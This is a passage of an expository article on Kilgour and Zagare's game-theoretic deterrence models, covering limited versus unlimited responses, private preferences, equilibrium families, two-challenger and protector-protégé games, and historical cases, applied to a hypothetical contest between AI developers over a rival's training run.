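An extra level can also weaken deterrence. A Hard/Soft B deters a Hard A if the conflict cannot go beyond limited interference, but not if A can raise it to a level at which only A is willing to fight, an advantage strategists call escalation dominance. Zagare's *NATO, Rational Escalation and Flexible Response* (1992) extended the analysis to three levels and found that escalation dominance at any of them was usually destabilising. The last level remained the best guide to whether the status quo would hold. His earlier *The dynamics of escalation* (1990), which linked two games by a different method, found deterrence stable as long as neither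 player had a credible threat in the second game.

Giving B a Limited response as well as an Unlimited one changes the outcome in only one of the eight pairings, a Hard A against a Hard/Hard B. B must be willing to fight at the lower level, so that it will respond at all, and at the upper level, so that A will not escalate further. Being able to interrupt a Hard rival's run therefore gains a developer nothing if it cannot answer a larger attack.

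This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that B prefers accepting the run to All-out conflict. A developer convinced that A's model would be catastrophic might prefer All-out conflict. If B does, it will never accept the run, because an Unlimited response always gives it a better outcome. A then stays out, even if B has no credible threat at the lower level.

The model also assumes that All-out conflict is worth the same to a player no matter who escalates first. In *Assessing Competing Defense Postures*, Zagare and Kilgour credit R. Harrison Wagner with pointing this out and accept that real players would probably prefer to strike first. They made the assumption to keep the mathematics manageable, and acknowledge that it overstates the likelihood of responses in kind.

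The assumption may not suit sabotage, since a first attack could destroy the other side's means of retaliating. If a Hard A could get 42 rather than 25 from All-out conflict by escalating first, it would no longer stop at Limited conflict, which gives it 40. A Hard/Hard B would then expect only 30 from a Limited response, so it would accept the run as long as striking first was worth less than 50 to it. A would therefore get its run in the one pairing where the Limited response had helped. If striking first were instead worth 55 to a Soft/Hard B, and A gained no such advantage, B would attack immediately, so A would not start.

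### When the limited threat is not capable

So far, A has preferred the status quo to Limited conflict, so B's limited threat has been capable. Suppose instead that A is falling behind and values the status quo at only 30, while Limited conflict still gives it 40. A Hard A facing a Hard/Hard B now starts the run, B interferes, and A stops because B would strike back if A went further. The outcome is Limited conflict, even though both players knew what would happen. Kilgour and Zagare give this order of preferences as an example of how limited conflict can arise without private information.

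An incapable limited threat is necessary for this result in their game, but not sufficient. With the status quo still at 30, a Hard A facing any other type of B starts the run and B accepts it. A Soft A does not start the run, because B would make an Unlimited response and leave A with 20. The unlimited threat remains capable and can deter A on its own.

The limited threat can also fail because the interference is too mild. Suppose the status quo is again worth 60 to A, but a two-week outage hardly bothers it, so Limited conflict is worth 70. A Hard A now starts the run against either type of B that is Hard at the lower level, and the conflict stays limited in both cases. Even against a Hard/Soft B, A has no reason to escalate, because winning that way is worth only 45. These payoffs violate the game's usual assumption that A prefers winning by escalation to Limited conflict, but they may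 describe a well-funded developer with spare computing capacity better than the original ones do.

Making an incapable threat more believable does not help. In June 1998, NATO staged a large air exercise near Kosovo to deter Serbia from continuing its campaign there, but the campaign went on. Micah Zenko blamed the threat's lack of credibility, since the allies were openly divided over whether they needed United Nations approval to bomb. Quackenbush and Zagare reply that this explanation is incomplete, because even a fully credible threat would have failed if Serbia preferred being bombed to giving up the campaign.

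Kilgour and Zagare's historical case is the Seven Weeks' War of 1866. Prussia attacked Austria because, given Prussia's military advantages, Austrian resistance would not hurt it enough to make war unattractive. France's threat to defend Austria's integrity seems to have been credible and capable at the higher level, which helps explain why Bismarck offered generous terms after the decisive Prussian victory at Königgrätz, against the advice of his own general staff. The case fits the model imperfectly because the higher-level threat came from France rather than Austria, and Austria may not have known how great an advantage Prussia's breech-loading rifles and railways would give it. Kilgour and Zagare argue that Prussia's knowledge of this advantage is what matters, since Prussia had to decide whether to attack.

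## Limited and unlimited responses when preferences are private

When each developer knows the other's preferences, A starts the run only if B will concede, so the two never fight. Kilgour and Zagare also analysed a version of the game in which each player knows only its own preferences. In that version, A may start the run expecting B to concede, but B may respond by taking part of A's cluster offline.

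B has four types, so describing A's beliefs about B would normally require three probabilities. To illustrate, Kilgour and Zagare use just one. B is Hard with probability p at the lower level and, independently, with the same probability at the upper level. If p is 0.5, each type has a 25 per cent chance. If p is 0.75, the chances are 56 per cent for Hard/Hard, 19 per cent each for Hard/Soft and Soft/Hard, and 6 per cent for Soft/Soft. The probability that A is Hard is p<sub>Ch</sub>.

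### The families of equilibria

The perfect Bayesian equilibria of this game fall into five families.

| Family | Who starts | How B responds | Possible outcomes | Beliefs behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Neither type of A | B never has to respond | Status quo | A expects a response that would leave it worse off |
| No-Response | Both types of A | Every type accepts the run | B concedes | B thinks A is probably Hard. A thinks a B that interfered would probably yield later |
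| No-Limited-Response | A Hard A always, a Soft A always or sometimes | Accepts the run or makes an Unlimited response | B concedes, A yields, or All-out conflict. The status quo holds if a Soft A does not start | Some types of B think A is likely enough to yield |
| Constrained Limited-Response | A Hard A always, a Soft A always or sometimes | Usually a Limited response if Hard at the lower level. Other types accept or escalate | Mostly B concedes or Limited conflict. The status quo holds if a Soft A does not start | A thinks a B that interferes is likely enough to strike back |
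| Escalatory Limited-Response | A Hard A always, a Soft A always or sometimes | Some types that are Hard at the lower level make a Limited response | Any outcome, including the status quo if a Soft A does not start | A thinks a B that interferes will probably yield |

The equilibria in the Deterrence family rely on two very different threats. In the equilibrium that Kilgour and Zagare call Det1, every type of B would answer the run with an Unlimited response. A Soft/Soft B would do this only if it thought A was at most 4/9 likely to be Hard. If B had previously put that chance at 80 per cent, it would have to believe that starting the run makes A look softer, the same odd belief as in the game with only an Unlimited response. Det1 exists for all values of p and p<sub>Ch</sub>, but Kilgour and Zagare find the belief implausible and doubt that the equilibrium would arise in practice. Det2 relies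 on the milder threat of limited interference and does not have this problem.

In the No-Response equilibrium, A gets its run without resistance. Zagare compares this to the end of the Bosnian crisis in 1909, when Russia gave in to Austria-Hungary and Germany.

No-Limited-Response equilibria occur when A is less likely to be Hard. If p<sub>Ch</sub> is 0.5 and p is 0.3, both types of A start the run, and B makes an Unlimited response if it is Hard at the upper level, which happens 30 per cent of the time. Half of those cases end in All-out conflict, and in the other half A yields. (The published table of equilibria lists Hard/Soft instead of Soft/Hard among the types that escalate here, which looks like a misprint because the payoffs give a Hard/Soft B no reason to escalate.) If A and B are both probably Soft, B may also bluff, so a B that dreads All-out conflict can end up in one.

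### Deriving deterrence by limited response

The thresholds for Det2 can be calculated from Kilgour and Zagare's published payoffs by working backwards. A Hard A is one that prefers All-out conflict (EE) to yielding (DE). The paper once has ED instead of DE in this definition, which must be an error because a Hard A gets 25 from EE and 45 from ED. Zagare and Kilgour give the correct order in their general analysis.

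Suppose A has started the run and B has made a Limited response. Only a B that is Hard at the lower level would respond this way, and the chance that such a B is also Hard at the upper level is p. A Hard A that escalates gets 25 if B strikes back and 45 if B yields. Its expected payoff from escalating is 25p + 45(1 − p), or 45 − 20p. Stopping gives it 40, so it stops if p is at least 1/4. A Soft A gets nothing from All-out conflict, so it stops if p is at least 1/9.

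If A starts the run, B interferes with probability p and A ends up with 40. Otherwise B accepts the run and A gets 100. Starting is therefore worth 40p + 100(1 − p), or 100 − 60p, to A. The status quo is worth 60, so A stays out if p is at least 2/3.

B's choice depends on what it would believe about A if A started the run. Let r be the probability B would then assign to A being Hard. A Soft/Hard B has the strongest incentive to depart from the equilibrium. It can accept the run, which is worth 50, or make an Unlimited response, which is worth 30r + 90(1 − r), or 90 − 60r. It accepts only if r is at least 2/3. Bayes' rule does not determine r, because A never starts the run in this equilibrium. But B can reasonably think that a developer willing to start despite a probable response is Hard.

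Det2 therefore exists whenever p is at least 2/3, whatever p<sub>Ch</sub> is. This fits Kilgour and Zagare's description of an equilibrium that exists only when p is large.

### Deriving limited conflict

If p is below 2/3, starting the run is worth more than 60 to A, so both types of A start as long as B's strategy stays the same. B learns nothing about A from the start of the run, so r equals p<sub>Ch</sub>. If A would stop after a Limited response, B's payoffs at p<sub>Ch</sub> = 0.8 are as follows.

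| B's type | Accept the run | Limited response | Unlimited response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard/Hard | 50 | 60 | 42 |
| Hard/Soft | 50 | 60 | 18 |
| Soft/Hard | 50 | 40 | 42 |
| Soft/Soft | 50 | 40 | 18 |

In the equilibrium called CLRE1, both types that are Hard at the lower level interfere, and the other two accept the run. By the same calculation from the published payoffs, CLRE1 requires p to be between 1/4 and 2/3. Below 1/4, a Hard A would escalate after a Limited response. CLRE1 also requires p<sub>Ch</sub> to be at least 2/3, because otherwise a Soft/Hard B would prefer an Unlimited response to accepting the run.

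According to Kilgour and Zagare, eight of the 14 main equilibria in their example allow limited conflict, but CLRE1 is the only one that completely rules out escalation. In other Constrained Limited-Response equilibria, A never escalates after a Limited response, but B may make an Unlimited one. If p<sub>Ch</sub> is 0.6 and p is 0.3, for example, Limited conflict happens 30 per cent of the time and B concedes 49 per cent of the time. In the remaining 21 per cent, a Soft/Hard B escalates immediately, and more than half of these cases end in All-out conflict.

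### Removing the limited response

Suppose p<sub>Ch</sub> is still 0.8, but B cannot interfere in a limited way and must either accept the run or try to destroy the project. Without the Limited column in the table above, accepting is the best choice for every type of B. If both types of A start the run, B therefore concedes at any value of p. The next table compares this result with one equilibrium of the full game at each of three values of p.

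| p | Without a Limited response | With a Limited response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | B concedes | Status quo holds (Det2) |
| 0.5 | B concedes | Limited conflict 50%, B concedes 50% (CLRE1) |
| 0.2 | B concedes | B concedes 84%, Limited conflict 12%, A escalates and wins 3%, All-out conflict 1% (ELRE3) |

At p = 0.75, the option to interfere keeps A from starting. At p = 0.5, A starts anyway, but the option still raises B's average payoff from 50 to 55. It lowers A's average payoff from 100 to 70, which A still prefers to the status quo.

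At p = 0.2, the option hardly helps B and introduces a small risk of All-out conflict. The equilibrium is an Escalatory Limited-Response equilibrium called ELRE3, in which a Hard/Hard B always interferes and a Hard/Soft B does so 75 per cent of the time. If B interferes, a Hard A escalates 31 per cent of the time and a Soft A stops. A Hard A is indifferent between escalating and stopping because a B that interferes is 25 per cent likely to be Hard at the upper level.

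Zagare describes limited conflict as a remote possibility under ELRE3 and says that a Hard Challenger often escalates. With these payoffs, three-quarters of Limited responses lead to Limited conflict. All-out conflict is much rarer, with a probability of p²/4, which is below 1.6 per cent because ELRE3 requires p < 1/4. Yet when A is probably Hard, ELRE3 is the only plausible equilibrium that can end in All-out conflict.

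The three equilibria in the right-hand column belong to what Zagare calls the Spiral Family. If A is probably Hard, exactly one member of this family exists for any set of beliefs about B. (The fourth, Det3, does not occur under the simplifying assumption that one probability governs both levels.)

The name refers to an older disagreement, which Zagare and Kilgour took up in *Deterrence Theory and the Spiral Model Revisited* (1998). Deterrence theorists hold that credible and capable threats prevent or contain conflicts, while spiral theorists say they often lead to cycles of reciprocated conflict. The political scientist Robert Jervis complained that neither side specified when its theory would not apply. In this game, the same option to interfere can prevent a challenge, lead to a contained fight or begin a spiral, depending on what A believes about B.

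### The limited response as a signal

Kilgour and Zagare's main finding is that a conflict can stay limited when a Limited response surprises A, which started the conflict because it thought B would probably concede. The response shows A that B is Hard at the lower level. If A also concludes that such a B is likely to strike back at the upper level, it stops. They infer that a limited conflict between two motivated and capable opponents probably begins with a miscalculation by the side that started it.

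The surprise is essential because a Limited response leaves A with 40, less than the 60 it gets from the status quo. If A knew that B would interfere and planned to stop when B did, A would be better off not starting. A must therefore think a concession is likely enough to justify starting, but also fear retaliation enough to stop once B interferes.

The numerical example does not show the signalling very well. B's types at the two levels are independent, so A learns nothing about B's upper-level type when B interferes. At p = 0.5, A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B would strike back, both before and after B interferes. A stops because this chance was already above the 25 per cent needed to make escalation unattractive.

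A Limited response signals that B may also fight at the upper level if a B that is willing to fight at one level is more likely to be willing at the other. Suppose B has a 15 per cent chance of being Hard/Hard, 5 per cent of being Hard/Soft, 3 per cent of being Soft/Hard and 77 per cent of being Soft/Soft, with the lower level listed first. A initially puts the chance that B is Hard at the upper level at only 18 per cent, and a Hard A would escalate at that estimate. After a Limited response, A raises its estimate to 15/20, or 75 per cent, and does not escalate. Limited conflict happens 20 per cent of the time.

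A company's willingness to fight at the lower level may also be weak evidence that it would fight at the upper one. A company without government backing, for instance, may well be Hard at the lower level and Soft at the upper one. Suppose A thinks B is 75 per cent likely to be Hard at the lower level, but only one in ten companies that are Hard at that level is also Hard at the upper level. Det2 then fails, though it would have worked if the chance of B being Hard at the upper level had also been 75 per cent. When p<sub>Ch</sub> is 0.8, ELRE3 replaces it. A starts the run, and B interferes only 30 per cent of the time, because two-thirds of Hard/Soft companies give way rather than risk escalation.

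In Zagare's account of July 1914, Germany and Austria-Hungary both expected Russia to stand aside, but they drew opposite conclusions when it responded by mobilising only against Austria. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, concluded that Russia would probably go further if Austria pressed on. He urged Vienna to settle for a temporary occupation of Belgrade and then talk to Russia directly. The Austrian foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, still did not expect Russia to fight, and it was his government that would decide whether to press on. German beliefs fitted CLRE1, and Austrian beliefs fitted ELRE3.

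Zagare thinks the Russian mobilisation changed Bethmann-Hollweg's mind, but some historians credit a warning that Britain would probably not stay out of a war involving France. Others, including Fritz Fischer, thought the chancellor only wanted to put the blame for a war on Russia. If either group is right, the episode is weaker evidence that limited responses work as signals.

The Korean War is another of Kilgour and Zagare's examples. In 1950, United Nations forces advanced past the 38th parallel despite Chinese warnings, because their commanders thought China was unlikely to intervene. Within days of China's intervention, the American defense secretary, George Marshall, decided to try to limit the war. Earlier writers had blamed the advance on rigid thinking. Kilgour and Zagare accept that rigid thinking may have shaped the commanders' beliefs, but argue that both the advance and the later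 restraint were rational given those beliefs.

Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) also treat the opening moves of a crisis as highly informative. They contend that a challenger's readiness to use violence should depend on whether the defender responded violently, and consider how military capabilities, allies and domestic instability might alter this relationship. In the two-level game, by contrast, the severity of a Limited response is fixed. Interference for an hour looks the same to A as interference for a month, so B cannot signal greater resolve by doing more damage below the threshold.

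### Massive retaliation and flexible response

Kilgour and Zagare apply these results to the two main American defence policies of the early Cold War. Under massive retaliation, the Defender had no credible threat at the lower level. A Defender known to be Soft at that level never makes a Limited response, because it always does better by conceding. Limited conflict therefore cannot occur in equilibrium.

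Flexible response was meant to supply the missing option. *Perfect Deterrence* (2000) recounts that the United States adopted it after the Democrats came to power in 1961, and that NATO followed in 1967 after a long debate. In the model, flexible response corresponds to a lower-level threat that nobody doubts. Limited conflict then becomes possible, but only in Escalatory Limited-Response equilibria, and Kilgour and Zagare consider it unlikely. They find that limited conflict is most likely when the Challenger is unsure whether the Defender would answer in kind, which they think is true of most real attempts to protect a third party.

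*Assessing Competing Defense Postures* concludes that limited options generally add little to the stability of deterrence. A policy of no first use, under which the Defender does not cross the threshold first, might justify the forces it needs under relatively rare conditions. A "war fighting" deployment never benefits the Defender.

Limited options look more effective under the payoffs used above, at least in one equilibrium. If everyone knows that B is Hard at the lower level, B needs only a 25 per cent chance of being Hard at the upper level for Det2 to exist. If A started, it would end up with a payoff of 40 and would not dare to go further. But having a Limited response available does not guarantee Det2. With p<sub>Ch</sub> at 0.8, the No-Response equilibrium also exists, and if both sides expect it, A can carry out its run without a response from B.

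### Several equilibria for the same beliefs

Kilgour and Zagare report that every combination of credibilities has between two and six equilibria. Whenever there is an equilibrium in which limited conflict can occur, there is also one in which it cannot. The conditions they give for limited conflict are therefore necessary but not sufficient.

At p<sub>Ch</sub> = 0.8, the full game has Det1 and the No-Response equilibrium at all three values of p in the comparison above, in addition to the equilibrium shown there. The game without a Limited response also has a deterrence equilibrium, in which B would lower its estimate of the probability that A is Hard from 0.8 to 2/3 or less after the run. The comparison therefore shows what a Limited response makes possible but does not predict which equilibrium will occur.

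The equilibria coexist because Bayes' rule does not restrict beliefs about moves that nobody makes. In the No-Response equilibrium, B never interferes, so A can believe that if B did interfere, it would be at most 25 per cent likely to strike back. A Hard A would then escalate. A Hard/Hard B could expect no more than 36 from interfering, compared with 50 from accepting the run, so it accepts, and A never learns that its belief was wrong. The belief is especially pessimistic about B at p = 0.75, because three-quarters of the Bs that are Hard at the lower level would strike back.

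Zagare defends the belief by arguing that a Hard/Hard Defender is more likely than a Hard/Soft one to escalate immediately, so a Defender that only responds in kind is probably Hard/Soft. But the payoffs give a Hard/Hard B more reason to try a Limited response. If A then escalates, a Hard/Hard B gets 30 and a Hard/Soft B gets only 20. If A stops, either type gets 60. At p<sub>Ch</sub> = 0.8, neither type gains by escalating immediately. If A reasoned this way, it would stop after a Limited response, so a Hard/Hard B would make one and the No-Response equilibrium would no longer hold.

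Kilgour and Zagare raise the same kind of objection against Det1. Accepting both objections would leave only the Spiral Family when A is probably Hard, so there would be a single equilibrium for each set of beliefs about B. That would make the model's predictions much sharper, but it would also require a stricter definition of equilibrium than perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Kilgour and Zagare mention such refinements but do not try to apply them.

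The calculations also assume that the players maximise their expected payoffs. Critics have proposed replacing this assumption with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight. Sörenson (2024), in *Prospects of Deterrence*, applied prospect theory to a central game in deterrence theory. This changed how likely the players were to choose each move, but not the general dynamics. The result suggests that the pattern of deterrence, limited conflict and escalation is more reliable than exact thresholds such as 2/3.

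### Accidents and the single threshold

In CLRE1, a limited conflict can never become all-out, because crossing the threshold is always a deliberate choice. In Schram's model, however, a conventional war can escalate by accident.

Suppose that in the numerical example p is 0.5, p<sub>Ch</sub> is 0.8, and one in ten limited conflicts accidentally becomes all-out. Limited conflict is now worth 38.5 to a Hard A instead of 40, and 57 to a Hard/Hard B instead of 60. Everyone still makes the same choices as in CLRE1, but all-out conflict happens 5 per cent of the time instead of never. The risk also makes deterrence slightly easier, since A would now stay out once p reached 0.65. If more than one in six limited conflicts escalated by accident, a Hard/Soft B would rather accept the run than interfere.

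The game also relies on a threshold that both players recognise, and attacks on a training run may not have one. Adding more levels would not solve this, because A could still misjudge which level B had reached.

### Cases chosen after the fact

Zagare matched the game to events whose outcomes were already known, though he points out that he did not design it with any particular event in mind. The match sometimes depends on how he groups the actors. In explaining 1914, he treats Germany and Austria-Hungary as a single Challenger but attributes the war to a disagreement between them about Russia, and a single player cannot hold both beliefs at once.

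Kilgour and Zagare name three more crises in which a Challenger changed course after unexpected resistance. France backed down when Britain opposed its plans for the upper Nile at Fashoda in 1898. The Soviet Union dropped its blockade of Berlin after the Western allies resisted in 1948, and it withdrew its missiles from Cuba in 1962. In all three, the Challenger abandoned its attempt. In the model, this counts as Limited conflict only because the payoffs for that outcome cover the ways the conflict might end.

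The explanation of the Cuban case has also changed. In the 2007 article, the American blockade apparently surprised the Soviet government and served as the warning. In his later summary of the theory, Zagare reports his 2016 argument that Nikita Khrushchev believed the United States was ready to remove the missiles by force even before it announced the blockade. Both versions end in a constrained equilibrium, but in the second the limited response did not change Khrushchev's mind.

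Zagare considers such case studies limited evidence for the theory and gives more weight to a 2011 statistical test by Stephen Quackenbush. Quackenbush built a data set of pairs of states with a realistic prospect of conflict, estimated how each side valued the possible outcomes, and found general support for the predicted equilibria. He used logit models, a standard way to estimate how likely an outcome is. In *Unified Theory and Test of Deterrence*, Signorino and Tarar (2006) had warned that ordinary logit models can mislead when each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Their warning was about earlier studies, and how far it applies to Quackenbush's depends on how well his statistical model captured the structure of the game.

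The Suez crisis of 1956 fits the two-player game least well. Britain and France invaded Egypt with Israel a few months after Egypt nationalised the canal, and the Soviet Union threatened nuclear retaliation. Kilgour and Zagare think the American reaction probably convinced Britain and France to withdraw, because the two countries feared further diplomatic damage if they alienated Washington. The United States was the Challengers' own ally, and the game doesn't include a player in that role.

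## What a third party changes

The third party at Suez was an ally of the Challenger. A third party can also be a second Challenger waiting for an opportunity, an ally the Defender has promised to protect, or another target the Challenger could attack instead. Researchers have built a three-player game for each of these cases.

### Two Challengers

Suppose one Challenger is ready to act now and another will act only if the first does. Zagare (2023), in *Double deterrence*, argued that only this case needs a new model. A Defender can treat two unrelated disputes separately, and two Challengers that act as one amount to a single player. His Double Deterrence Game has the following moves:

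1. The first Challenger makes a demand or leaves the status quo alone.
2. The Defender complies or defies it.
3. If the Defender complied, the second Challenger can make its own demand, which the Defender then accepts or resists.
4. If the Defender defied the first Challenger, that Challenger backs down or presses on. If it presses on, the second Challenger joins in or stays out.

The Defender's threat against each Challenger may or may not be credible, so there are four types of Defender. A Staunch Defender is Hard against both Challengers and a Submissive one is Soft against both. A Semi-Staunch Defender is Hard only against the first, and a Semi-Submissive one only against the second.

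The first Challenger has three types. If the Defender defies it, a Determined one presses on, a Hesitant one backs down, and a Cautious one presses on only if it expects the second Challenger to join. The second Challenger also has three types. One is willing to fight the Defender either alone or alongside the first Challenger, one is willing to fight only alongside the first Challenger, and one is unwilling to fight at all.

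These types combine into 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 games. If everyone knows everyone's preferences, backward induction gives these results.

| Defender, against the first Challenger | First Challenger | Second Challenger | Games | Does the status quo hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Any type | Any type | 18 | Yes |
| Soft | Hesitant | Any type | 6 | Yes |
| Soft | Cautious | Would not join | 2 | Yes |
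| Soft | Cautious | Would join | 4 | No |
| Soft | Determined | Any type | 6 | No |

Zagare counts only four games in which the second Challenger's type makes a significant difference. In each, a Cautious first Challenger goes ahead because it can rely on the second to join.

When deterrence fails, the Defender always complies with the first demand. A Submissive Defender then gives the second Challenger what it wants too. A Semi-Submissive Defender would resist, so the second Challenger makes a demand only if it is willing to fight alone. If it does, the two fight. In the two-level game, players who knew each other's preferences never fought as long as every threat was capable. Here they can fight because the first Challenger's success has changed the situation. The second Challenger would rather fight than accept the new situation, so the Defender's threat against it is no longer capable.

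Zagare then makes preferences private and analyzes the game in steps. He first leaves out the second Challenger, which restores the game where the Defender's only response is Unlimited. He then asks when a Cautious Challenger's guess about the second Challenger would affect its decision to start. That guess matters most when the Defender and the first Challenger both have intermediate credibility, where the separation equilibrium exists. In that equilibrium, Determined Challengers always start, Hesitant ones never do, and Cautious ones may or may not.

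The payoffs used earlier for that game show why. The first Challenger gets 60 from the status quo, 100 if the Defender complies and 0 if it has to back down. Suppose the first Challenger is Cautious, so it gets 20 from a fight that the second Challenger joins and −20 from fighting alone, and that only a Hard Defender would resist. If the second Challenger is certain to stay out, the first issues a challenge only if the Defender is less than 40 per cent likely to be Hard. If the second is certain to join, that limit rises to 50 per cent. The second Challenger therefore affects the first's decision only when the Defender is between 40 and 50 per cent likely to be Hard. If that likelihood is 45 per cent, the first issues a challenge if it thinks the second is more than 78 per cent likely to join.

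Zagare expects this danger zone to appear when a rising Challenger has almost caught up with the Defender or has just overtaken it. He advises concentrating on the Challenger that would move first, even if it is the weaker one, because the second has no chance to act if the first does not. He writes that this conclusion surprised him.

The advice depends heavily on the assumption that a Defender that is Hard against the first Challenger would rather fight both Challengers than comply. Zagare says it is unclear how well his conclusion would hold under a weaker assumption. Suppose the Defender would fight one Challenger but not two, and everyone knows this. A Determined first Challenger then gets its way if the second would join and stays out otherwise. The second Challenger therefore decides the outcome when the first is Determined as well as when it is Cautious, so the Defender has much more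 reason to try to keep the second neutral. Zagare also holds the Defender's credibility fixed when the second Challenger's turn comes, which leaves out any effect on the Defender's reputation.

### Protecting an ally

In the second arrangement, the Defender wants to protect a third party. Kilgour and Zagare's *Uncertainty and the role of the pawn in extended deterrence* (1994) treats this third party as a pawn, a prize with no choices of its own. The Challenger acts if it values the pawn enough, and the Defender resists if it also values the pawn enough. Their model always has a single equilibrium.

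A protected party can usually give in before its protector gets involved, or look for another protector if the first one lets it down. Zagare and Kilgour added both options in the Tripartite Crisis Game, which they introduced in *Alignment patterns, crisis bargaining, and extended deterrence* (2003). They call the protected party the Protégé.

In the running example, suppose that a state has undertaken to protect developer B. B's rival, A, demands that B cancel a training run and threatens to attack its cluster otherwise. A is still the Challenger, but the state is now the Defender and B is the Protégé. The game goes as follows:

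1. A makes the demand or leaves the status quo alone.
2. B concedes or holds firm.
3. If B holds firm, the state supports it or stands aside.
4. If the state supports B, A backs down or presses on, and pressing on means conflict. If the state stands aside, B has to give in, and it then stays where it is or moves its staff and models to another country.

Moving abroad is B's version of what Zagare and Kilgour call realignment. During the Bosnian crisis, German leaders feared that Austria would turn to Britain and France if Germany didn't support it. In 1913, Germany declined to back Austria in a later Balkan crisis, and Austria gave in but remained Germany's ally.

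Zagare and Kilgour (2006), in *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence*, worked through a version with these payoffs.

| Outcome | A | B | The state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A makes no demand | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| B concedes at once | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| The state supports B and A backs down | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| The state supports B and A presses on | 1 if Determined, −1 if Hesitant | 4 | 1 |
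| The state stands aside and B stays | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| The state stands aside and B leaves | 8 | 1 if disloyal, −1 if loyal | 0 |

A knows whether it is Determined or Hesitant, and B knows whether it is loyal or disloyal, but the other players can only guess. Everyone knows the state's preferences. If B stays, the state would rather abandon B than fight, but it would rather fight than lose B.

### Why firm support is a mixed blessing

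The state gets 10 if A never makes its demand. Once a Determined A has made it, the state prefers B to concede, because the state then gets 4, compared with 1 from a conflict. A firm promise of support can keep A from making the demand, but it also encourages B to hold firm, because B gets at least 4 with certain support and 2 from conceding. If the state promises nothing, B concedes, so A can count on getting 10 and makes the demand.

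Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing called this the deterrence-versus-restraint dilemma. The standard example of too much support is Germany's "blank check" to Austria in 1914, which left Austria with little reason to settle its dispute with Serbia.

The emboldened ally also helps deterrence work in this game. If B were going to concede anyway, A would make its demand no matter what the state had promised. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013) make a similar point about alliances in general in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*. They agree that alliances create moral hazard, meaning that allies take more risks because they do not bear the full burden of a war. But they show that this risk-taking can deter an attacker and so make the alliance safer.

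The state's promise also has to be credible. Suppose A has made the demand, B has held firm, and the state is sure that A is Determined. Supporting B is worth 1 to the state. Standing aside is worth 2 if B stays and 0 if B leaves, so the state supports B only if B is at least 50 per cent likely to leave. When B is that likely to be disloyal, B knows it will get support and holds firm. A would get at most 1 by making the demand, so it never does, however likely it is to be Determined.

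A two-player model cannot produce this result, because B deters A by threatening its own protector. B is safer if it might well leave the protector than if everyone knows it is loyal.

A developer with good offers from abroad could therefore count on more protection than one tied to its home country. A state that stopped B from taking its models abroad would weaken its own reason for defending B. This follows only if the state cares more about keeping B than about the run. If it considered B's run vital, it might always prefer a conflict to abandoning B. Zagare and Kilgour set that case aside as uninteresting, because the state would always support B, B would always hold firm and A would never make a demand.

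### Leaving support uncertain

If B is less than 50 per cent likely to be disloyal, the state cannot credibly promise to support B every time. In the plausible equilibria, the state supports B only some of the time, which Zagare and Kilgour call a straddle strategy. For a similar purpose, the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 is deliberately vague about when the United States would help Taiwan, to deter China and restrain the government in Taipei.

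The next table gives the likelihood of each outcome if A is 50 per cent likely to be Determined, calculated from the published payoffs and rounded.

| Chance that B is disloyal | No demand | B concedes | A backs down | Conflict | State stands aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (Deterrence Equilibrium) | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 48% (Separating Equilibrium) | 50% | 2% | 0 | 24% | 24% |
| 30% (Weak Crisis Equilibrium) | 47% | 4% | 1% | 22% | 25% |

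In the middle row, the state supports B half the time. That is just enough to make a loyal B indifferent between conceding, which gives it 2, and holding firm, which gives it 4 half the time and 0 otherwise. A always makes the demand if it is Determined and never does if it is Hesitant. In the bottom row, a Hesitant A also makes the demand about 5 per cent of the time.

In these two equilibria, uncertain support works well against a Hesitant A but never stops a Determined one. It restrains B even less, which still holds firm in more than 90 per cent of the crises.

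Restraint works better if A is almost certain to be Determined. Suppose A is 98 per cent likely to be Determined and B is only 10 per cent likely to be disloyal. B then concedes about three-quarters of the time, because its chance of support is still only about a half and support would almost certainly lead to conflict. But in this case, the Strong Crisis Equilibrium, even a Hesitant A always makes the demand, so the state restrains its ally without deterring A at all.

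B's threat to leave can also encourage a challenge. In the 2003 analysis, which covers a wider range of preferences, the threat dissuades a Challenger that is willing to fight but has only a weak or moderate motive. If the Challenger stands to gain a great deal, the same threat may prompt it to act. A gets 8 if B leaves the state and 6 if B stays, so breaking up the partnership can be one of A's reasons for making the demand.

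### Britain's half-hearted promise in 1914

Zagare and Kilgour use the game to defend Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary in 1914, who never made it clear whether Britain would fight for France. Grey wanted to deter Germany without encouraging France, and indirectly Russia, to take risks. Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, later wrote that a clear and timely declaration of solidarity might have prevented the war.

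According to Zagare and Kilgour, Grey could not have made such a declaration credibly. The cabinet was divided, and public opinion favoured neutrality until German troops entered Belgium. They think his policy was sound but bound to fail once Germany preferred a general war to backing down. In the Moroccan crises of 1905 and 1911, a Hesitant Germany confronted France and then gave way, which fits the Weak Crisis Equilibrium.

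Timothy Crawford had blamed the failure on the other allies available to France and Germany, arguing that a third party's attempt to hold back two adversaries tends to fail when they have good alternatives. Zagare and Kilgour reach nearly the opposite conclusion, because in their game a Protégé with an attractive alternative is the one that gets reliable support. They also doubt that a lack of Austrian help alone would have kept Germany out of a war with France.

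The case is a weak test of their explanation, though. They concede that France seems to have had no choice in July 1914 comparable to realignment. Britain hesitated because it was unsure what would happen if it abandoned France, and they treat this as equivalent to uncertainty about France's loyalty. The case therefore supports the general idea that a protector with mixed motives will be vague, but it provides little evidence about whether being ready to leave makes an ally safer.

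A protector may be able to reveal its intentions without a binding promise. *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* (Trager 2015) found that a third party's statements of support for a protégé can be credible even if making them does not directly lower the third party's payoff, because they influence what the protégé does. With the payoffs above, if the state falsely claimed that it would defend B, B would be more likely to hold firm. If B did hold firm, the state would get 2 or 0 instead of the 4 it gets when B concedes. A state that does not intend to help therefore has a reason to keep quiet. In a two-player dispute, a Soft Defender has no such reason, since claiming to be Hard does not lower its payoff.

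### Choosing whom to attack

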